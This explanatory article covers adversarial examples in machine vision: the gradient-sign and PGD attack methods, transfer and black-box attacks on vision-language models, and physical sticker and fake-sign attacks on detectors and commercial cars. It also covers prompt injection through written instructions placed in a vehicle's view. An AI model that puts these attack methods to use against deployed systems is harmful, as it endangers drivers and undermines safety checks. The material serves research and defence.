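# Adversarial examples in machine vision: why they cause misclassification and what they show about interpretability

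## What adversarial examples are and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, even though its true class has not changed. The best-studied cases are images. A photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added to its pixels still looks like a panda, yet an image classifier may label it a gibbon with near certainty. Researchers reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and commercial AI models still show it in 2026.

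Adversarial examples matter to engineers because attackers could use them, and to scientists because the reason they exist is still unsettled. A complete account of how a network recognises pandas must also explain how the same network labels an identical-looking picture "gibbon".

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers that record the brightness of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Many programs rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. An image classifier passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results, called activations, become the inputs to the next layer. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a small set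 of weights slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map.

The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the largest logit becomes the predicted label.

A loss function, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The loss is high when the network gives y a low probability. During training, a program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation can be done for the pixels, with the weights held fixed, to find how the loss would change if each pixel became a little brighter. Most attacks start from this pixel gradient.

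Anyone with a copy of a network can read every activation, but nothing indicates what the activations represent. Interpretability research tries to work out which properties of an image they represent and how they combine to produce the output, in terms that a person can follow and check. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an expert who compared the activations for a panda photograph with those for an adversarial version that the network labelled a monkey. Neurons that responded to the panda's ear in the original did not respond in the adversarial version, and the expert conjectured that the network misclassified the image because it had not detected the ear.

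### The formal definition

Let x be an image with correct label y, and let f(x) be the label that the network predicts. An adversarial example is an image

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y, so any wrong label will do. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t, for a class t that the attacker chose beforehand. Some definitions, including the one that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) give in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare f(x′) with the network's original prediction instead of the correct label, which makes a difference only where the network was already wrong.

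Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms permit quite different perturbations. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and shifting every one by 8 brightness levels out of 255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 12.2 could instead switch only about 148 values from fully dark to fully bright. Papers on ℓ∞ attacks often write a budget of 8/255 as 8.

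The formulas for making adversarial examples do not include a test that the true class has stayed the same. A small limit on the size of the change is meant to ensure this, but a large limit does not. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, for which a wrong answer is meaningless. A norm also does not capture every change a person would overlook. Some attacks, for example, alter road signs in ways that are visible but unremarkable.

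### The discovery and the one-step attack

Attacks on machine learning are older than deep learning; spam filters were an early target. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a surprising result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*: networks with excellent accuracy on photographs failed under changes that people could hardly see. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they sought the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 norm, that makes the network output that label while all pixel values stay in the valid range. They could not solve this optimisation problem exactly, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a weighting at which the label changed.

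The method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. Their best-known pictures come from AlexNet, an influential classifier of the time, which labelled every altered image "ostrich". They chose these examples at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 255.

Researchers had been interpreting individual units by collecting the images that activate each one most strongly and noting what those images have in common. In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues did this for random combinations of units as well, and the resulting sets of images looked just as coherent. They concluded that meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations.

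A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimisation with a single step, which they derived from the argument that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces the gradient to +1 or −1 for each pixel value, so every value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. In the paper's demonstration, the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, the label became "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the perturbation alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

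### Projected gradient descent

One step is crude, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack. Its update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region. The attack begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient there and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has now drifted more than ε from where it started, the projection resets it to the nearest permitted value; in practice the program also keeps it within the valid brightness range. Then the cycle repeats, typically for somewhere between 7 and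 100 steps. For a targeted attack the program subtracts the step instead of adding it, and uses the loss for the target class, so that the network's probability for that class rises.

A toy case shows one full step. Take an image of three grey pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), whose true class is "cat", and a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Suppose that the cat logit minus the dog logit is

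m = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.

For the original image m = 0.30, which softmax converts to a 57% probability of "cat". Let ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, and suppose the random start is (0.46, 0.21, 0.80). At this point m = 0.14, and the gradient of the loss is about (−1.40, 1.86, −0.93). Its signs are (−1, +1, −1), so the loss rises if the first and third pixels darken and the second brightens. A step of 0.02 in these directions gives (0.44, 0.23, 0.78). The first pixel is now 0.06 from its original value, which exceeds the budget, so the projection moves it back to 0.45. At (0.45, 0.23, 0.78), m = −0.01 and the label is "dog". The perturbation is δ = (−0.05, 0.03, −0.02), with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.062. Further steps would move the image to (0.45, 0.25, 0.75), where m = −0.15, the lowest value this budget allows.

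In a real network the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD could stop at a low one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images of handwritten digits (from MNIST) and small colour photographs (from CIFAR-10). The peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the small networks they used, but it cannot exclude a rare high peak that gradients do not lead to.

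### Access and transfer

PGD needs gradients, so it is a white-box attack, one made with full access to the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, as is usual for someone outside the company that runs the model. The attacker can still build adversarial examples on a different model and submit those, and they can fool the target model too, which is called transfer.

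Szegedy and colleagues found in their first experiments that adversarial examples transfer between networks. They split the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000, then trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second half. Adversarial examples made for the first network caused 100% error on it, 26.2% on the second network and 5.9% on the third, where random noise of similar strength caused 2.4%. These perturbations were close to the smallest that would work on the first network. When the researchers enlarged them by about 40% on average, error rose to 98% on the second network and 43% on the third, while random noise of the same strength still caused less than 3%. Two networks with no training images in common therefore share some of their weaknesses, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this.

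### Training against attacks

The obvious remedy is to include adversarial examples in the training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack and cut one network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

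min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice, the program takes a batch of images, perturbs each one with a few steps of PGD against the current network, updates the weights using the perturbed images with their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch.

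With large budgets, networks trained on one-step examples resisted only those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained with PGD sometimes output the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, the larger network in the study classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training, and 87.3% after PGD training with a budget of 8 brightness levels. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy, the share still correct under attack, was 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

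Robust accuracy always refers to a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it. The same network scored 64.2% when the 7-step examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its normal accuracy, when they came from a version without adversarial training. Testing with only the latter examples would have made the network seem robust. Many proposed defences have failed in roughly this way. Wiyatno and colleagues report that researchers broke several defences shortly after a major conference accepted them in 2018. Those defences had made the gradients useless to standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

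### Noise, ordinary errors and altered training data

Random noise causes far fewer errors than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In the MNIST experiment, noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 caused errors on 2.2% to 2.6% of digits, while perturbations of about that size designed for the network caused errors on 100%. The network still classified about half the digits correctly when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read them. Random changes to some pixels raise the network's score for a class and changes to others lower it, so the effects mostly cancel. An attacker chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that the effects add up. Training on noisy images therefore gives little protection against adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with two kinds of noise, the error rates on adversarial examples were still 86% and 90%.

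Ordinary test errors are mistakes on unaltered images, such as a badly written 7 that the network labels 1. The three digit-recognition networks made such mistakes on about 2% of test images. A network can have a low test error and still have 100% error on adversarial examples, because a random sample of natural images almost never includes the altered images that an optimiser finds.

Adversarial examples differ from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to the training set to change the model's weights. A poisoned model might, for instance, misclassify any picture that contains a certain mark. An adversarial example leaves the weights unchanged and exploits what the model learned in ordinary training.

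### Current vision-language models

Most of the classic experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Many current AI systems are vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into activations and a language model writes text from them. These models have no fixed list of labels, so a targeted attack tries to make the model describe the altered picture as if it were some other picture. In 2023 an attack of this general kind on Google's Bard succeeded for 22% of images, according to the review of earlier work in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

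Attackers have no access to the weights of commercial models, so they rely on transfer. They adjust the perturbation until the altered picture and the target picture produce similar activations in each of several public image encoders, then submit the altered picture to the commercial model. Another language model scores how closely the commercial model's description of the altered picture matches a description of the target, from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the score is above a set threshold.

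Two evaluations tested recent models in this way with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of pictures and a threshold of 0.3. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, and trained a separate network to supply a better starting point than random noise.

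| Model | Evaluation | Threshold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Shahgir and colleagues | 0.5 | 36.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Shahgir and colleagues | 0.5 | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Shahgir and colleagues | 0.5 | 72.1% |

The two rates for GPT-6.1 Sol come from different attacks, pictures and thresholds, so they do not conflict. A score of 0.3 can reflect a loose resemblance. When Zhao and colleagues required the description to match every keyword people had assigned to the target, success fell to 20% on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

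Success rates depend heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the same attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs for the GPT-6 models, and at 4/255 no attack in the comparison exceeded 20% on them. These results are for attackers without access to the models' weights, who worked through public encoders. Someone with the weights could run the same attack and others, so the rates are weak evidence of how small a perturbation would suffice in the worst case.

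Models also differ in vulnerability, for reasons nobody has established. Among small open models, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at its larger budgets and only about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Reasoning in text before answering does not seem to help much. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98% of pairs against o3, an older OpenAI model that reasons about images step by step. For some pictures, o3's response mentioned suspicious visual artifacts but still described the attacker's target in its final answer.

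## Altered road signs in tests on models and commercial cars

In a digital attack, the attacker can edit the image a network receives, but on a road the attacker can change only the sign, which a camera then photographs from positions the attacker does not control. Road tests show whether a perturbation still works under those conditions. The better ones also show whether one network's mistake causes the car as a whole to fail, which happens much less often than the mistake alone.

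### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known test, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it a speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They first identified the practical limits on such an attack. The light and the camera's distance and angle change as a car approaches. The attacker can alter only the sign, whereas digital attacks usually alter the background too. Because a camera may miss very faint changes and a printer reproduces only some colours, with errors, the researchers made the stickers plainly visible. They shaped them like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

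Eykholt and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that worked on average across many pictures of the sign, whereas an ordinary attack searches for one that works on a single image. Some of the pictures were photographs taken from different distances and angles in different light, and others were copies that a program had cropped, brightened or distorted. Averaging favours patterns that fool the network from most positions over patterns that work from only one. The method also penalised colours that printers reproduce poorly and confined the changes to chosen areas of the sign.

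The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built, with full access to the weights. LISA-CNN recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, replacing the German stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7% accuracy. For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the label the attacker had chosen and also classified an unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

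| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full-size poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign, faded arrow | LISA-CNN | 73.3% | – |

Each success rate in the stationary tests comes from only 15 images, so 80% means 12 images. Some of the successes were narrow. With the abstract stickers, LISA-CNN's probability for "speed limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%, and "stop" was nearly always the second most probable class.

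A bigger limitation is that a person cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the picture, as it had during the optimisation. With partly random crops, the success rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although the label was still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases. A car can't rely on manual cropping, so it uses an object detector, a network that has to find the signs in a whole street scene as well as name them.

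### The objection from object detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that this difference would make the attacks harmless. An approaching car photographs a sign many times, and a perturbation that works at one distance will usually fail at others. If the software takes a majority vote over recent frames, a few errors will not change the result.

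Researchers printed stop signs with perturbations from three standard digital attacks and showed them to YOLO, a widely used detector. From half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those with the strongest perturbation. From a metre and a half, it found 28% and 27%, so the perturbation made almost no difference. The researchers then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In one run, it labelled an altered sign a sports ball for two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

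This was a fair test of the attacks that existed at the time, none of which aimed to work from many distances, but it was weak evidence that no such attack was possible. YOLO missed most of the unaltered prints at the longer distance, so a perturbation could not make detection much worse. The researchers also acknowledged that their method of attacking detectors was not ideal. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, and wrote that building one should reveal a good deal about how networks represent patterns.

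In October 2017, a follow-up from the same group, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported that the sticker-covered signs from the classifier experiments did not fool the common detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. At that point, the group saw no evidence that any pattern could fool them. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) built such patterns themselves, though they needed large perturbations.

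Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted their method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The version of YOLO they attacked divides a scene into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so it misses a sign only if the "stop sign" score stays below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes. The researchers therefore minimised the highest of these scores, and also required the pattern to work when the sign's position, size and perspective changed. Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with a poster over it and in 63.5% with stickers. The poster also transferred to Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

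These results refute the claim that changing viewpoints protect detectors, but not the argument about voting, because a sign that goes undetected in 63.5% of frames is still detected in more than a third of them. The tests covered distances of only up to about 30 feet, and the researchers left tests with moving vehicles for later work.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a more practical objection, that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes less skill than making an adversarial example. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope safely with a missing sign even if nobody attacks it. This is a good argument against treating sticker attacks as a major danger. The stickers are still interesting as scientific evidence because they make the network misread a sign that people can read easily.

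### Tests on four commercial cars

For several years there was little evidence on whether these attacks worked against commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found six published attacks that had worked on physical signs. Only two of the six had been tested on a commercial vehicle, each on a single car model.

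Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They listed five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not reveal which four they tested, under an agreement with the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

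The team concentrated on hiding attacks, which try to stop the car from recognising a real sign. They chose the three that had transferred between models in earlier physical tests: RP2 (the detector attack by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them in consultation with the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (published rate 63.5%), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results that followed.

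The cars' software is secret, so the team designed the stickers to fool two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five functions. For each, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the empty roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

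Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. Neither attack worked on that car when the team swapped the detectors, and no attack affected its speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the transfer rates in the original papers averaged 51.6%.

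Success against research models poorly predicted success against these cars. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle in its original study, yet it failed on all four cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

The 100% figures are rough because they come from only three runs per combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would succeed in all three runs about one time in five. The evidence that the attacks are generally weak is much stronger, since it includes 84 failed runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands, although the team tested at most one model from each.

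The two averages also measure different things. The original papers mostly reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

### Spatial memorisation

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, because their software had stored its type and location until the car passed that point. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

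With this design, the car registers a sign after a single successful detection. Suppose that a sign is in view for four seconds, that the car needs one second to store it, and that an attack has an 80% chance of working in each second, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work in all four seconds, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To fake a sign, it has to work in only one of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%. A study that averaged over frames would give both attacks the same score of 80%.

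The difference is even greater when an attack always fails in one of the four seconds. If it always works in the other three, its average success rate is 75%, but it never hides a sign and always fakes one.

In general, if pⱼ is the probability that the attack works in the j-th of m periods, then

P(hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

P(faked) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

Both formulas assume that the periods are independent, which is doubtful because the same sticker in the same light will tend to either work or fail throughout a drive. If it does, hiding a sign is easier than the first formula suggests, and faking one is harder than the second suggests.

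Wang and colleagues used these formulas to re-evaluate the three attacks under white-box conditions, with printed signs at distances of up to 30 metres and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per drive |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE shows how weakness at one range of distances can make an attack fail. It worked in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres of the sign and in 74.5% at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, where a car would have had ample opportunity to detect the sign. When the researchers tried the attacks on six other public models, average success fell from 39.1% of frames to an estimated 12.6% of drives. For SIB, which can either hide a stop sign or fake one, the estimated transfer rate per drive was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

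But spatial memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and the car that the attacks fooled did store them. The low speed may also have mattered. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes more than 20 seconds to cover the roughly 50 metres from the starting point to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so the cars had far more chances to detect the sign than they would have in traffic.

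### Fake signs and written instructions

If one detection is enough, attacks that make a detector report a sign that isn't there should work better on real cars, and the limited evidence suggests that they do. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce designs that people see as logos or street art but a detector classifies as a particular road sign. Someone could print such a design on a billboard or T-shirt without touching a real sign.

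In outdoor tests on public detectors, the designs succeeded 83.3% of the time on average. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of cases in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, while the fake 5 km/h limit worked in more than 96% of cases in all conditions. The researchers then drove two production cars from leading brands past the designs, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the cars' memory of signs between runs. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign. This rate is higher than the 6.67% in the hiding tests, as spatial memorisation predicts, but the comparison is only suggestive because the cars and attacks were different.

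A car that shows a false sign on its display will not necessarily make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ma and colleagues studied braking only in simulation, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials. Three older designs never made it stop, which the researchers attribute mainly to the simulated car detecting them at too short a range to react in time.

The disguise was also imperfect. When the researchers asked 121 people about the images, 21% said the design contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% who said so of a genuine one. Only 41% thought they might come across the design in daily life.

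Many studies still test attacks only on models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, reports successful attacks using patches along the edges of traffic signs, but its tests used sign classifiers and A4 prints much smaller than real signs.

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which interpret the scene in words before choosing an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested several of them in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one patch meant to hide pedestrians at a crosswalk and another meant to disturb steering on a highway. Each decision affected the simulated car's later behavior, as it would in a real car, which makes this a better test than a set of still images, though it is still a simulation.

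These systems can also read text, so written instructions can mislead them. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed signs with misleading instructions in view of AI systems for driving, drone landing and aerial tracking, and of a real robotic vehicle. They report that this worked better than earlier attacks. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), text placed in the surroundings succeeded more than 80% of the time against a camera-equipped ground vehicle, despite changes in distance and lighting and some motion blur.

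Attacks that use written instructions matter for safety, but they are poor evidence about adversarial perturbations. The model reads the text as a person would, and the error is that it follows the instructions. A sticker attack, by contrast, makes the model misread a sign that a person reads correctly.

### Use on public roads

As of December 2026, no one appears to have documented a malicious use of an adversarial road sign on a public road. Such an attack could go unnoticed, since a driver whose car missed a stop sign would probably blame the car. But vandals have easier methods, and the tests on commercial cars suggest most published hiding attacks would fail.

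The closest example to real use comes from people trying to avoid surveillance. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell* describes a demonstration at the Def Con security conference in August 2026. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern after about 31 million trial runs, then drove it past a Flock camera, which identifies vehicles and reads their number plates. According to Swearingen, the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car. This was a single public test with the owner's car, and the pattern was conspicuous to everyone nearby.

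### Stripes, stereo cameras and the question of cause

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that simple repeating patterns can disturb depth estimates from stereo cameras, without any adversarial optimisation. When a strange pattern makes a car brake, the cause may therefore have nothing to do with what a network has learned, even though the pattern looks like an adversarial example.

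A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. For each point in the left picture, the software looks for the same point in the right picture and measures how far it has shifted. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Suppose that, for a particular camera, the distance in metres is 120 divided by the shift in pixels, so that a shift of 12 pixels means 10 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 8 or 16 pixels matches almost as well as the correct one. The software may then place the object at 15 metres or at 7.5. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

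C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns),

where C is the mismatch between the two pictures at point x for a shift d, s is the spacing of the pattern and n is any whole number.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes researchers projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. With one commercial camera, Bhupathiraju and colleagues made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. The article notes that a striped fence could cause the same error by accident. In a real driving test, half a second of the projected pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework.

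A repeated pattern alone does not always fool a depth model. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away, and the attack had no real effect without optimisation. The spacing of the pattern or the choice of depth model might explain the difference.

The patterns in the stereo study affected three deep-learning models and two classical matching algorithms. The classical algorithms have no trained weights, so their errors cannot come from anything learned in training. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to the way stereo systems sample pixels and calibrate the two images, and they propose a defence that detects ambiguous matches and suppresses the resulting errors.

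Less can be said about the stop signs, because a road test records only what was in front of the camera and what the car displayed or did. The result also depends on the camera, the detector, the detection threshold, the memory for signs and the rules for displaying them. Suppose that stickers lower the score that two cars' detectors give a stop sign from 0.60 to 0.45. A car with a threshold of 0.25 still detects the sign, but a car with a threshold of 0.50, which its manufacturer might choose to avoid false alarms, misses it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable car may have done worse than research models because it was designed to reduce false alarms or because it ran older software, but they could not test either explanation without access to the system.

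Access to the weights does not solve the problem by itself. Eykholt and colleagues had that access and noticed that their attack depended on where they put the stickers on the sign. They suggested that objects have strong and weak areas for a classifier. Ma and colleagues went a little further by generating images of stop signs with one property missing at a time. When the text was missing, detectors recognised 82% of the images as stop signs, while people recognised 19%. When the usual shape was missing, detectors recognised 62% and people 35%. The detectors apparently relied less on the text than people did, although the experiment used only three designs for each missing property.

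Findings like these show which parts of a picture affect the output, but they are compatible with very different explanations of what happens inside the network. For example, the network may respond almost linearly to many small changes, rely on patterns in the training data that people ignore, or have features that interfere because they share the same activations. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to control the training data or measure and change the activations. Lu and colleagues had expected that a pattern able to fool a detector from most viewpoints would reveal how networks represent what they see. Researchers produced such patterns within a year, but the optimisation requires only gradients, not knowledge of what the activations represent.

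## Mathematical explanations of why a small change is enough

An attacker can sometimes fool a network by changing each value in a photograph by only one brightness level in 255. Researchers have offered several mathematical explanations, and they proved most of their results for simplified networks or artificial data. Such a proof establishes the cause in that setting, but it applies to a network trained on photographs only if the network and the photographs meet its assumptions. Much of the debate is therefore about those assumptions.

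### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can cause deep networks to misclassify images because the networks are too linear. Some researchers had initially suspected that the networks were too nonlinear, with outputs that jumped erratically between similar images.

A linear classifier's score is a single weighted sum of the input values, w · x. A perturbation δ therefore changes the score by

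w · δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ.

If no input value may change by more than ε, an attacker can raise a linear model's score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. Each change raises the score, so the total increase is εmd, where d is the number of input values and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 input values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that ε = 1/255. The worst perturbation then moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. With two classes, that can cut the probability of the correct class from 95% to 5%.

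Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. Each product is +εm or −εm with equal probability, so the expected change is zero. The variances of independent terms add up, which gives a total variance of dε²m² and a standard deviation of εm√d, here about 0.015. The worst case exceeds this typical random change by a factor of

εmd / (εm√d) = √d ≈ 388.

If the weights differ in size, the factor is a little smaller, about 0.8√d, or 310, for weights drawn from a bell curve. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that for linear classifiers the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to an attacker is proportional to √d. This explains why random noise had little effect in the early experiments on handwritten digits.

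Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed that a model does not have to be deep to be vulnerable. They trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and the one-step attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The one-step attack treats the loss as linear, so its success on deep networks is evidence that this approximation is often good enough.

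*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of the input space. The paper reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that a path in the attack direction crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. These results do refute exact linearity, but the slope may change very little from one region to the next, and the sum above would then still be roughly right.

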